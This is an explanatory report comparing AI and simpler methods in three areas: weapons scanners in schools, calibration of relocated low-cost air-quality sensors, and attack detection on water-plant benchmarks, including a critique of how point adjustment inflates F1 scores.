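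In a trial of pillar-type scanners on Los Angeles's transit system, secondary screening averaged 12 to 15 seconds a person, the Santa Monica Daily Press reports. At that rate, if 3,600 students an hour walked through Express and it flagged 23 percent of them, as in Dorchester County, about three people would have to check alarms continuously. If it flagged 50 percent, as in Utica, it would take six or seven.

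Staff also cost more than the scanners. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the Granite School District pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for the security staff who run the scanners. The EFF says Evolv's scanners cost five times as much as metal detectors. At those prices, metal detectors would save the district $224,000 over four years, but needing 22 percent more staff would cancel that saving. Express could therefore be cheaper even if it saved only a third of the labour that Evolv advertised. Whether it saves any labour depends on the false alarm rate at a setting that catches knives.

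No published trial appears to have compared AI scanners and metal detectors directly by sending the same people, with the same bags and some hidden replica weapons, through both and then searching everyone. LA Metro's *Weapons Detection Systems Pilot Findings* (2025) comes closest, but it covers millimetre-wave radar and dual-lane scanners at two transit hubs and no ordinary metal detector. Evolv was among the vendors, and LAist reports that the agency knew of the New York results when it ran the test.

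Without a trial like that, the claim that Express does worse than a metal detector is unproven. There is much stronger evidence that Evolv lacked support for claiming Express did better.

### What schools have done since

New York had stopped using the scanners by February 2025, when a deputy police commissioner told the city council that they were "not in use at all", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Status of NYPD's electromagnetic weapons detection systems* (2025). Utica replaced Express with traditional metal detectors, and the injured student sued the city, the school district and Evolv, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

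Most customers seem to have moved in the other direction. Evolv announced in February 2026 that East Baton Rouge Parish in Louisiana had replaced its walk-through metal detectors with Express and now had it in 12 high schools. The company says more than 1,300 school buildings use its products; the FTC put the number at over 800 in 2024. Evolv added 70 customers, including those outside education, in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

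Schools have reasons beyond convenience for using Express. It has caught guns, most recently at McKinney High School in Texas, where police charged a student in November 2026, according to WBAP's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026). The security director of the Niagara Falls schools told Cera and Koppelman that the scanners are "a huge deterrent". Weapons incidents fell by 71 percent during a pilot in Alexandria, Virginia, and the number of knives and similar weapons fell by 72 percent in a year in Prince William County. Neither comparison had a control group, and a metal detector at the door might deter students just as well. A fall in the number of weapons found could also mean that the scanner is missing them. An alarm is also only useful if someone acts on it. At a Pittsburgh school in November 2024, Express flagged a student's gun, but staff failed to confiscate it.

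Other AI systems look for visible guns in security camera footage. Antioch High School in Nashville used one made by Omnilert. In January 2025, a student there killed another student and himself with a pistol. The software did not detect the pistol because no camera running it had a view of the gun. Undark reports that the school had no metal detectors, which critics say would probably have found the gun.

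Hempfield Area School District in Pennsylvania agreed to try a CurvePoint system that uses an AI model to find concealed weapons from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. The district has put the launch on hold, reportedly because the system confused weapons with school supplies, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. For now, the district is keeping its OpenGate scanner, a pair of pillars that detects metal with a magnetic field.

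## Neural calibration of air-quality sensors moved to a new place

Schools tune a weapons scanner at the door where they use it, but owners of cheap air-quality sensors usually calibrate them in one place and use them in another. Several research teams have measured how much accuracy the sensors lose in the move. These errors affect public-health warnings rather than accident prevention. *Evaluating and improving the reliability of gas-phase sensor system calibrations* (Vikram, Collier-Oxandale and colleagues, 2019) describes a community network in Imperial County, California, that aims to inform decisions such as keeping children with asthma indoors. A reading that is too low on a day with bad air could lead adults to send those children outside.

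### Why cheap gas sensors need correcting

A low-cost sensor costs £10 to £100, while installing an official monitoring station costs £10,000 to £100,000, according to *Machine learning calibration of low-cost NO2 and PM10 sensors* (Nowack, Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, 2021). Cheap sensors could cover streets that will never have a station, but they respond to much more than the gas they are meant to measure.

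Casey and Hannigan (2018), in *Testing the performance of field calibration techniques for low-cost gas sensors*, describe how two common types of sensor work. One type, which measures carbon dioxide, shines infrared light through a small chamber of air and measures how much the gas absorbs. Cheap versions don't control the temperature or pressure in the chamber, and water vapour changes the absorption. Over months, dust gets in and the lamp may dim, so the response to the same amount of gas weakens, a gradual change called drift.

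A typical ozone sensor has a heated metal-oxide surface. Oxygen from the air sticks to the surface and raises its electrical resistance. Ozone adds more oxygen and raises the resistance further, while carbon monoxide removes oxygen and lowers it. The same resistance can therefore mean a little ozone in clean air or more ozone in air that also contains carbon monoxide. Humidity and temperature also alter the response.

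Laboratory calibration is rarely enough to correct for all this. When Nowack and colleagues tried the manufacturer's calibration in London, it did worse than guessing the average pollution level every hour. Researchers therefore prefer co-location. They put the sensor beside a reference instrument for several weeks, so that both sample the same air, and fit a formula that converts the sensor's signals into the reference readings. Then they move the sensor and keep using the formula.

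### A linear formula and a small neural network

The simplest formula is a linear model. For carbon dioxide, Casey and Hannigan used

r = p₁ + p₂s₁ + p₃s₂ + p₄s₃,

where r is the concentration at the reference instrument, s₁ is the signal from the carbon dioxide sensor, s₂ is the temperature and s₃ is the absolute humidity. Fitting the model means choosing the four coefficients p₁ to p₄ that give the smallest squared error over the training period. One degree of warming always changes the result by the same amount, p₃, whether the air is dry or humid.

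Their neural network passed the same three inputs through two layers of three units each. Each unit added up its weighted inputs and applied an S-shaped function to the total. The network had 28 adjustable numbers instead of four, enough to represent a temperature effect that grows with humidity. To limit overfitting (fitting quirks of the training data that won't recur), the researchers held back every other day of data and stopped training when the error on those days no longer fell.

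This comparison is cleaner than most because both models use the same signals from one instrument and differ only in how flexible their formulas are. It does not compare pure physics with machine learning, since both models learn from examples.

### Carbon dioxide: the trouble was time

Between 2014 and 2017, Casey and Hannigan placed up to ten boxes of sensors around Colorado and New Mexico. They tested each calibration for about a month at a site that also had a reference instrument. The training data came from both before and after the test month in some tests, and only from after it in others. The carbon dioxide results, in parts per million (ppm), are averages over two boxes.

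| Test | Training data | Network RMSE | Network bias | Linear RMSE | Linear bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeley, spring 2017 | Same site, before and after | 6.3 | +0.6 | 9.9 | −0.3 |
| Boulder observatory, summer 2015 | Same site, before and after | 10.0 | −2.6 | 10.6 | −1.3 |
| San Juan Basin, summer 2015 | Across Colorado, before and after | 8.4 | −0.6 | 7.8 | +0.3 |
| Greeley, autumn 2016 | Same site, later only | 42.4 | +39.6 | 8.6 | −3.5 |
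| Boulder observatory, summer 2016 | 60 km away, later only | 54.4 | +48.4 | 11.8 | +0.7 |

Casey and Hannigan attribute the network's two large failures to the time gap between training and testing rather than to the move. The 42.4 ppm error occurred at the site where the network was trained, and moving it across the state did little harm when the training data came from both sides of the test month. Their carbon dioxide sensors lost sensitivity as they aged, so a network fitted to the weaker signals of 2017 would be expected to read too high on the stronger signals of 2016, and it did.

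Most of the network's error was bias. Squared RMSE is the sum of the squared bias and the squared remaining scatter. At Greeley in autumn 2016, the bias was 39.6 ppm and the RMSE 42.4 ppm, so bias made up 87 percent of the squared error. At the observatory it made up 79 percent. The network still tracked changes in the gas concentration fairly well, but around the wrong level. Subtracting the bias would have left errors of roughly 15 ppm at Greeley and 25 ppm at the observatory, still about twice the linear model's.

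The linear model probably handled the same drift better because a straight line keeps its slope outside the range of the data used to fit it, while the training data don't determine the shape of a network's curves there.

The evidence for these two failures is weaker than the numbers make it look. Each involves only two boxes. The humidity sensors in all the boxes also failed during the autumn at Greeley, so the researchers used humidity from the reference instrument instead and drew no strong conclusions from that case. The linear model's tiny average bias at the observatory may also understate its error, because errors of opposite sign in the two boxes would cancel.

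Outdoor carbon dioxide isn't itself harmful, but the researchers measured it as a sign of nearby combustion and stagnant air. Ozone matters more for health, and moving the sensors to a new place worsened calibration more for ozone than for carbon dioxide.

### Ozone: relations that hold at one site

For ozone, the linear model again had three inputs: the ozone sensor, temperature and humidity. The network also had inputs from four sensors for other gases. Errors are in parts per billion (ppb).

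| Test | Training data | Boxes | Network RMSE | Linear RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeley, spring 2017 | Same site, before and after | 2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Boulder observatory, summer 2015 | Same site, before and after | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Greeley, autumn 2016 | Same site, later only | 2 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Dawson School, summer 2014 | Central Denver, before and after | 1 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| San Juan Basin, summer 2015 | Across Colorado, before and after | 7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
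| San Juan Basin, spring 2015 | Across Colorado, later only | 4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Boulder observatory, summer 2016 | 60 km away, later only | 2 | 12.2 | 5.8 |

The extra gas signals can improve ozone estimates in two ways. The network can use them to correct for the effect of other gases, such as carbon monoxide, on the ozone sensor, and this correction should work anywhere. It can also use them to infer the ozone level from local conditions. Car exhaust contains carbon monoxide along with nitric oxide, which destroys ozone, so ozone beside a busy road tends to be low when carbon monoxide is high. A network that learns this relation can be accurate at the station but wrong at Dawson School, which stands among open fields closer to oil and gas wells and has a different mix of gases. The network can use weather in a similar way, since ozone forms in sunlight and tends to peak on warm afternoons.

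The 2016 observatory test gives some direct evidence that the extra signals made the network less accurate. Limiting the network to the linear model's three inputs reduced its RMSE from 12.2 to 6.3 ppb and its bias from −11.1 to −0.2 ppb. But at Dawson School, the linear model was more accurate with every set of inputs the researchers tried, so the network's flexibility may also have mattered there. That result comes from a single box and a short training period.

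In the spring test in the San Juan Basin, however, the seven-input network had less than half the linear model's total error. Temperatures there were lower than in the training data, and the linear model read 16.1 ppb too high on average. Both basins produce oil or gas, which may have kept the relations between gases similar enough for the network to use.

Casey and Hannigan also picked the best model and inputs for each test separately. Neural networks then did best in six of seven ozone tests and three of five carbon dioxide tests. But Casey and Hannigan made these choices by comparing results with a reference instrument at the new site, and someone who had one there would have much less need of the cheap sensor.

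Neither kind of model captured the highest ozone levels at Dawson School, above about 70 ppb, because ozone in central Denver had not risen that high during training. The US eight-hour limit is also 70 ppb, so the models failed at about the level where a warning would matter.

### Nine sensor packages, three stations

Vikram and colleagues isolated the effect of place more deliberately. They put three sensor packages at each of three official stations in California and rotated them over about six months, so that every package spent time at every station. Two stations were in the San Diego area, one in a residential district and the other near a border crossing used by heavy lorries. The third was in Shafter, a rural town 250 miles north, near farms and oil wells.

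For each package, the researchers trained linear regression, two sizes of neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate ozone and nitrogen dioxide from the same six signals. At the training station, linear regression had the highest average error and the random forest the lowest. At a new station, the errors rose and the gaps between models narrowed sharply. The random forest got worse by the most, linear regression by the least, and the neural networks were in between.

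Linear regression still had the highest average error after the move, so this experiment doesn't show that a simpler model is more accurate in a new place. Its advantage is that the error measured at the station is a fair guide to the error in use. A health agency can allow for a known error of 8 ppb more safely than for an error of 3 ppb that may have doubled without anyone noticing. (Those two figures are invented.)

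The design probably exaggerates how much accuracy the flexible models lost when they were moved. The test minutes were chosen at random from the same weeks as the training minutes, so nearly every test minute was close in time to a training minute with almost the same air. This raises the scores of models that can memorise at the original station, which makes their later drop look larger. Each change of station was also a change of date, so the measured drop includes any effect of the date change.

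After the sensors were moved, scatter roughly doubled and bias grew by a much larger factor. Many of the large ozone errors at Shafter occurred at humidity levels that the training data covered, so unfamiliar humidity doesn't explain them. Vikram and colleagues concluded that the random forest had overfitted to its training station.

The best model differed across other relocation studies. Vikram and colleagues cite Bigi and colleagues, who calibrated sensors at a rural site and found that random forests were the most accurate at two urban sites. They also cite Malings and colleagues, who found that simple regression worked best for carbon monoxide and more complex models worked best for nitrogen dioxide. *Leveraging machine learning algorithms to advance low-cost air sensor calibration* reports that, for fine particles, random forests transferred between individual sensors better than linear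 regression did.

In London, Nowack and colleagues moved one unit and found that ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, often matched or beat a more flexible method. They didn't test neural networks. They do point out that random forests can't predict values outside the range of their training data, so a forest trained on a clean street can't predict the higher pollution levels of a dirtier one.

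### New dates are not new places

In many tests of neural calibration, the sensor stays in one place. Fang, Bate and Griffin (2021), in *Are Neural Networks Really the Holy Grail?*, used 4,000 hourly readings from one nitrogen dioxide unit beside a busy junction in York. They compared linear regression with a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences of readings. When they trained on at least 60 percent of the data and tested on the final tenth, the network usually did better. When they lengthened the test period instead, regression did better at every length of 30 percent of the data or more.

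Fang and colleagues also altered one input at a time to imitate a faulty sensor. Doubling the average temperature reading raised the regression's RMSE from 6.7 to 13.7 and the network's from 9.1 to 18.3, in units the researchers could not disclose. Regression was more robust to changes in four of the five inputs. But the network's error fell to 6.5 when they replaced the humidity readings with a constant, which suggests that the network was poorly fitted to begin with. They concluded that the choice of data and settings could matter more than the choice of method.

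*Evaluating machine learning model performance in a two-step colocation process* (Frischmon, Porter and colleagues, October 2025) compared eight kinds of model in Los Angeles and found that none was best for every pollutant. Linear regression was best for a group of toxic hydrocarbons that includes benzene, but worst for nitrogen dioxide, where it sometimes predicted negative concentrations. These scores all come from the stations where the models were trained. At one of the field sites, the tree-based models gave much lower hydrocarbon peaks than the linear and neural models, and there was no reference instrument to show which were right.

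Sengupta, Bush and colleagues (April 2026), in *A temporal deep learning framework for calibration of low-cost air quality sensors*, trained recurrent networks on data from a single device at a station in Oxford. They reported good results on "unseen" data from a new week at the same station, although RMSE rose from 1.45 to 2.37 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles and from 1.80 to 2.86 for nitrogen dioxide. They compared the networks with an earlier random forest, not with a linear model, and left tests at other sites to future work. The study is decent evidence that such a network can stay useful for a while where it was trained, but it doesn't show whether the network would still work after a move.

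Researchers have started to make relocation a standard test. *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (Yun, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public data set that includes the task of calibrating a sensor at a location left out of training. The paper reports strong results for the team's own small neural network, but all five locations are in one university laboratory. The particle reference is also a cheap sensor, from the same product family as one that Nowack and colleagues bought for £20, so a model could match the reference closely and still give inaccurate particle levels.

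### Calibrating for the move

Casey and Hannigan recommend training for several weeks to a month both immediately before and after a deployment, at a station with similar pollution sources. Under those conditions they would use a neural network. They advise a linear model for ozone if the pollution sources differ, and for carbon dioxide if the training data were collected more than several months before or after the period of use.

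Training a model on data from several stations is meant to keep it from relying on patterns specific to one. Vikram and colleagues tested this while keeping the amount of training data constant. Adding data from a second station only slightly reduced the error at a third, while adding data from the destination station brought the error almost back to its original level. The gain came mainly from covering the conditions at the destination, and a second station helps only to the extent that its air is similar.

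Rotating every sensor through many stations is slow, so the researchers also built a two-part network. One part corrects each sensor's peculiarities, and the other, shared by all the sensors, converts the corrected signals into concentrations. Data from sensors at different stations can then be pooled. Compared with a random forest, the network cut the error by 6 to 13 percent for ozone and by up to 11 percent for nitrogen dioxide.

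Frischmon and colleagues dealt with drift and seasonal change by leaving one sensor box beside the reference instruments for the whole five-month campaign while the others were in the field. They ran all the boxes side by side for a few days beforehand and again afterwards to correct for differences between them. The calibration therefore covered the same winter weather as the field measurements, although not necessarily the same mix of pollutants.

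Much of the error after a move is bias, so a short check at the new site could remove a good deal of it. Someone runs a reference instrument or a freshly calibrated sensor beside the deployed one for some days, then subtracts the average difference from the deployed sensor's readings. The correction has to be repeated as the sensor drifts, and a single offset can't repair every fault. In Los Angeles, the models generally read too high in clean air and too low at the peaks, so the average bias was close to zero and subtracting it would have changed little. A check made only on clean days could even increase the error at the peaks, by lowering readings that were already too low.

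## Detecting attacks and faults in water systems

A water plant has dozens of instruments that can check one another, whereas an error in an air-quality sensor is hard to notice without a reference instrument beside it. If a valve is open but the meter downstream shows no flow, something is wrong, even if each reading is normal on its own. The cause could be a blockage, a broken meter or an intruder who has altered a signal.

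Software that looks for such contradictions works from the readings of calibrated sensors and doesn't replace them, so this section compares neural networks with simpler ways of analysing the same data. For several years, published scores suggested that neural networks found attacks almost perfectly, but much of that success came from how researchers scored them.

### Two test plants

Most of this research uses recordings from two test plants where researchers staged attacks. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a working treatment plant with six stages. *Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the SWaT data as readings from 51 sensors, pumps and valves, logged once a second. Water Distribution (WADI) is a distribution system with 123 sensors and actuators. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu,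 2025) reports that the SWaT recording covers seven days of normal operation and four with attacks, and the WADI recording 14 normal days and two with attacks.

| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 35 | 14 |
| Share of the test recording | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| Shortest attack | 101 seconds | 88 seconds |
| Average attack | 26 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Longest attack | 10 hours | 29 minutes |

The ten-hour attack accounts for about 66 percent of all the attack time at SWaT, which turns out to affect nearly every score below.

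Detectors usually learn only from normal days and then have to find the attacks. Joshi and colleagues explain that this can be difficult because an attacker can make small changes to readings or their timing that stay within the plant's usual limits but gradually push it towards an unsafe state. The labels mark only staged attacks, so the scores don't directly measure how well a detector finds ordinary faults.

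### Limits, straight lines and networks

The simplest detector checks each sensor against fixed limits. Engineers take the sensor's lowest and highest values from normal operation, and the software raises an alarm when a reading falls outside that range. This can't catch an attacker who keeps every reading within its range.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also accounts for how readings move together. For example, a flow meter and a tank's fill rate, both scaled from 0 to 1, might always be equal in normal operation. PCA finds the diagonal line that these readings form when plotted against each other. If an attacker makes the flow read 0.9 while the tank fills at 0.1, both values are within their limits, but the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). Each reading is off by 0.4, and a large enough error triggers the alarm.

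With 51 signals, the line becomes a flat surface with many dimensions. If z is the set of readings at one moment minus their normal averages, and the columns of U are the directions in which normal readings vary most, the error is

e = z − UUᵀz,

and the largest error on any sensor can serve as the anomaly score. PCA is fitted to data, as the linear formula for air-quality sensors was, so it is a simple model rather than a calibrated sensor.

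Neural detectors also look for large errors, but they can represent nonlinear relationships and usually use readings from a stretch of time instead of a single moment. Some compress a window of readings and try to reconstruct it, and others forecast the next reading. In principle, they could learn that a tank's level responds a few seconds after a pump starts, which PCA on single moments can't represent. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, describe two ways reconstruction fails. A very flexible network may reconstruct an attack as accurately as normal operation and so miss it. A network that is too limited makes large errors on complicated but normal behaviour, which causes false alarms.

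### How point adjustment rewards guessing

Researchers commonly score detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged moments that belong to an attack, and recall (R) is the share of attack moments that the detector flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both P and R are high.

Many papers apply a rule called point adjustment to the detector's output before calculating F1. If the detector flags at least one moment of an attack, every moment of that attack counts as detected. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the original reasoning that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look into the problem and find the rest. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule for power and water plants on the similar grounds that detecting the event matters, not how many times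 the detector's score crosses the threshold.

Crediting a detector with a whole attack once it flags any part of the attack is a sensible view of recall, but it lets a detector score well by guessing. A detector that ignores the sensors and flags 1 percent of seconds at random has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing a 100-second attack entirely. It therefore catches the attack 63 percent of the time, and gets credit for all 100 seconds after flagging about one. It would miss about one in six million attacks of average SWaT length, 1,560 seconds.

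Attacks make up 12.1 percent of the SWaT test recording, and this guesser gets credit for detecting nearly all of that time. Its false alarms cover 1 percent of the remaining 87.9 percent, or about 0.9 percent of the recording. Its precision is therefore about 0.93 and its F1 about 0.96, compared with an F1 of about 0.02 without the adjustment. In a control room, it would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

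Results on real data are similar. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports an adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI for random scores that flagged only 0.17 percent of time points. By that measure, random scores beat the study's best overall detector, a neural network, on both plants. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmarks and the worst unadjusted F1.

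The adjustment inflates precision because it multiplies the correct alarms but leaves the false ones unchanged. *Navigating the Metric Maze* points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid this and still fit the operator argument. The 1 percent guesser would then have a precision of 12 percent and an F1 of about 0.22.

Other researchers have developed stricter variants of point adjustment. In one, called PA%K, the detector has to flag at least K percent of an attack before it gets credit for the rest. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) explains that K = 0 is ordinary point adjustment, while K = 100 penalises even one missed moment. Another variant requires an alarm within a set time after the attack begins. This may be more useful for safety, because ordinary point adjustment gives full credit for an alarm in the last second of a ten-hour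 attack.

### "Quo vadis?"

*Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) brought these complaints together and added strong simple baselines. It scored simple detectors and published neural networks on the same data, with and without point adjustment. In the table, GDN, TranAD and Anomaly Transformer are neural networks. "Size of readings" treats all the readings at one moment as a single vector and uses its length as the anomaly score.

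| | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Limits on single sensors | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Size of readings | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.353 | 0.281 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.340 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 |

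With point adjustment, guessing scores higher than every real detector at both plants. Without it, PCA scores highest, and guessing scores about the same as flagging every moment. Limits on single sensors do little or no better than guessing, so simple methods don't always work well.

PCA's lead at SWaT is narrow. Researchers often rescale the errors before applying a threshold so that a noisy sensor doesn't dominate. Depending on the scaling, PCA's F1 ranged from 0.756 to 0.833 and GDN's from 0.685 to 0.810, and the table shows each method's best result. Sarfraz and colleagues also chose every alarm threshold using the test data, which no plant could do. They disliked the practice but followed it to match earlier papers. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on one threshold, puts GDN slightly ahead of PCA at SWaT, 0.762 to 0.744. PCA's lead at WADI is more convincing,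 because it beat GDN on both measures on a version of WADI with fewer signals.

Some papers use only 112 of WADI's 127 recorded signals, often without explaining which ones they dropped or why. GDN's plain F1 rises from 0.347 on the full set to 0.571 on the smaller one. A paper that compared its own result on 112 signals with someone else's on 127 could therefore report a large improvement without having a better detector.

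To examine what the networks had learned, Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a single linear layer to imitate each network's output and used that layer as the detector. At SWaT, the linear copy of GDN scored 0.808 against the original's 0.810, and the copy of TranAD scored 0.800 against 0.799. At WADI, GDN's copy did slightly worse than the original and TranAD's did better. The networks may well have learned complicated relations that help them forecast readings, but those relations did little to help them detect these attacks.

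One reason could be the ten-hour attack. A detector that flagged it perfectly and missed the other 34 would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.66 and a plain F1 of 0.79. Every SWaT detector in the table except random guessing and single-sensor limits scores between 0.77 and 0.83. We can't tell from the F1 scores alone which attacks each method found, but Sarfraz and colleagues report that the methods' attack predictions matched one another much more than they matched the labels. On a score that averages over attacks instead of moments, GDN falls to 0.385 and PCA to 0.574.

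### A benchmark that favours a network

In 2025, Boggia and colleagues reported much better results for a network. They measured how well the alarms matched the labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. Their best network, a version of the forecasting model iTransformer, scored 0.964 on SWaT and 0.825 on WADI. A baseline that used the raw readings as the anomaly score got 0.000 and 0.153.

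The comparison has several weaknesses. Boggia and colleagues don't say whether they applied point adjustment, although they credit code by TranAD's developers, and Sarfraz and colleagues complain that nearly all recent deep-learning papers use the adjustment, often without making this clear. The best network was trained on the full SWaT recording, while its rivals were trained on a tenth of it because they struggled with the full size. The benchmark doesn't include PCA. Its raw baseline closely resembles a detector based on the size of the readings, which reached a plain F1 of 0.782 in the 2024 tests. The baseline's score of exactly zero is therefore probably due more to scaling or the alarm threshold than to a lack of information in the readings.

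### Three measures, three winners

*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 methods using several measures without point adjustment. Its SWaT results come from the second half of the attack recording, which contains 14 attacks. CNN is a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, and the autoencoder is a network that compresses and rebuilds the readings.

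| | Affiliation-F1 | Corrected affiliation-F1 | AUC | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.4 | −4.6 | 50.1 | 19.6 |
| PCA | 61.5 | −3.0 | 92.1 | 77.1 |
| CNN | 11.6 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 82.4 |
| Autoencoder | 76.0 | 46.2 | 91.7 | 76.3 |

The methods rank differently on each measure because the measures assess different things. Random guessing scores much better than the CNN on the first measure, PCA and the CNN score nearly the same on AUC, and the CNN scores best on VUS-PR.

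Affiliation-F1 evaluates each attack separately, based on how close the alarms are to it in time compared with randomly placed alarms. Random alarms therefore have a precision of about 0.5. Zhong and colleagues' guesser flags half of all moments, so every attack has alarms right beside it and recall is close to 1. This gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, which is roughly the guesser's reported score. The corrected version removes most of this credit for guessing.

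The CNN's low score has a different cause. A detector that flagged one attack in 14 and raised no false alarms would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/14, for an F1 of 13%. The CNN's score is close to this, and four other networks in the study score between 11% and 12.3%. The correction doesn't change the CNN's score, which suggests it raised few false alarms.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Each moment counts equally, so longer attacks have more weight. The ten-hour attack falls in this half of the recording and makes up 84 percent of the attack time there. A detector that ranked that attack perfectly and the other 13 at random would have an AUC of 0.84 + 0.16/2, or 0.92. PCA, the CNN and the autoencoder all score within half a percentage point of that. The CNN's results are therefore consistent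 with detecting the longest attack and missing nearly all the others, but the scores don't prove it.

VUS-PR is based on precision and recall at every threshold, with a margin of varying width around each attack so slightly early or late alarms still get some credit. Because it includes precision, false alarms lower it more than they lower AUC when attacks are rare. It still gives the most weight to long attacks, which helps explain how the CNN can score highest on VUS-PR and lowest on affiliation-F1.

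Lyu (2026, *Did We Actually Fix It?*) used other data sets to test how easily random guessing can score well on the measures that have replaced point adjustment. A single set of random scores rarely came close to the best real detector on any measure. When Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, affiliation-F1 became easy to exploit after three attempts and AUC-type measures after about ten. PA%K and measures based on precision and recall held up almost throughout. VUS-PR, which is based on precision and recall, is therefore the most trustworthy measure in the SWaT table, and the CNN beats PCA on it by about five points. The networks had the advantage of training on a separate, attack-free recording, whereas Zhong and colleagues class PCA among the methods that work directly on a stream that contains attacks.

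Their plain F1 scores are harder to interpret. Five networks have the same score, 41.57, and guessing scores 7.9, although flagging half of all moments at random should score about 28.

Zhong and colleagues mainly argue that labelled examples of past attacks improve detection more than a more elaborate network does. They trained a small recurrent network, STAND, on the first half of the recording, with its 21 attacks labelled. It scored 76.9 on affiliation-F1 and 69.7 on the corrected version, far above PCA and the CNN, but 79.6 on VUS-PR, slightly below the CNN. At WADI, a variant of the random forest given the same labels did much better than STAND, with a VUS-PR of 73.6 against 39.7. The CNN, which had no labels, scored 35.4 and PCA 29.1. But few water plants have a record of 21 attacks to learn from, and a real intruder may do something the research team never staged.

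### An F1 of 0.98 in 2026

Joshi and colleagues reported an F1 of about 0.98 on SWaT data with a network small enough to run on an industrial controller. That is far above the plain F1 of 0.83 that PCA reached in 2024, but the two scores measure different things, because the new network did not have to find the staged attacks. Joshi and colleagues set the recorded attack labels aside and made their own with three rules. They marked a moment as anomalous if

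- a pump was on but the level in its tank did not change,
- a valve was open but the meter behind it showed almost no flow, or
- a pump or valve changed state but the related sensor barely reacted.

They then trained the network to reproduce these labels from ten signals, including the tank level, valve position and flow that the rules use. An F1 of 0.98 means the network learned the rules well. The rules themselves would score 1.0 by definition, and a controller could run them with a few comparisons per second.

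Joshi and colleagues took this approach because real plants seldom have labelled attacks, while engineers know how a pump should affect a tank. The network also scored 0.957 on WADI data without retraining. However, 60 percent of the WADI moments in that test are labelled anomalous, so a detector that flagged every moment would score 0.75. The staged attacks cover less than 6 percent of WADI's attack recording, so the labels must also mark a great deal of normal operation as anomalous. Joshi and colleagues rank their result above the 0.88 that an earlier unsupervised network achieved on SWaT, but the two scores aren't comparable because theirs measures how well the network matches rules and the earlier one measures how well a network finds attacks. It would be more useful to test the three rules directly on the staged attacks, alongside PCA and a network.

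Their survey of earlier work lists F1 scores on SWaT from 0.75 to 0.98. It covers networks trained on labelled attacks and networks trained without them, and doesn't show which results used point adjustment. A plant operator can't learn much from a high score in such a list without those details.

Some new networks are also evaluated without point adjustment, and their advantage is then smaller. Zheng and colleagues tested their network, SCAN, against 22 others and reported a VUS-PR of 0.499 on SWaT, compared with 0.446 for PCA and 0.583 for another network, KAN-AD. Several well-known networks scored around 0.1, no better than guessing. SCAN sorts normal behaviour into clusters, and the user has to choose how many. Across ten settings, from 5 to 50 clusters, its score on SWaT ranged from 0.24 to 0.50. It beat PCA at only three of these settings, and the main results use the best one.

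### Is SWaT a fair test?

In May 2024, Eamonn Keogh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside, told Sarfraz and colleagues that researchers should stop using the SWaT benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. Sarfraz and colleagues repeated the warning in their paper but still used SWaT because so many earlier results depend on it. Keogh and Renjie Wu had already argued that several other popular benchmarks contain mislabelled events, or anomalies so obvious that one line of code can find them.

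One attack dominates SWaT, which is reason enough to distrust small differences in scores, and studies also differ in the signals they use. The 2022 study that defended point adjustment left out two SWaT signals and one from WADI, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the full set. These problems weaken a win for PCA as much as a win for any network. The SWaT results are good evidence that researchers had not shown a need for complex networks, but much weaker evidence that PCA would protect a real plant better.

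Networks did better than PCA on a third water data set, GECCO, which comes from a 2018 industrial challenge. It contains real measurements of water quality, such as temperature, acidity and chlorine dioxide, with 22 labelled events. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PCA had a VUS-PR of 0.044, while SCAN scored 0.681 and several other networks scored above 0.45. Zhong and colleagues also found that a CNN scored well above PCA, 60.0 to 37.9, on what appears to be the same data, although the half they used for testing contains only one event.

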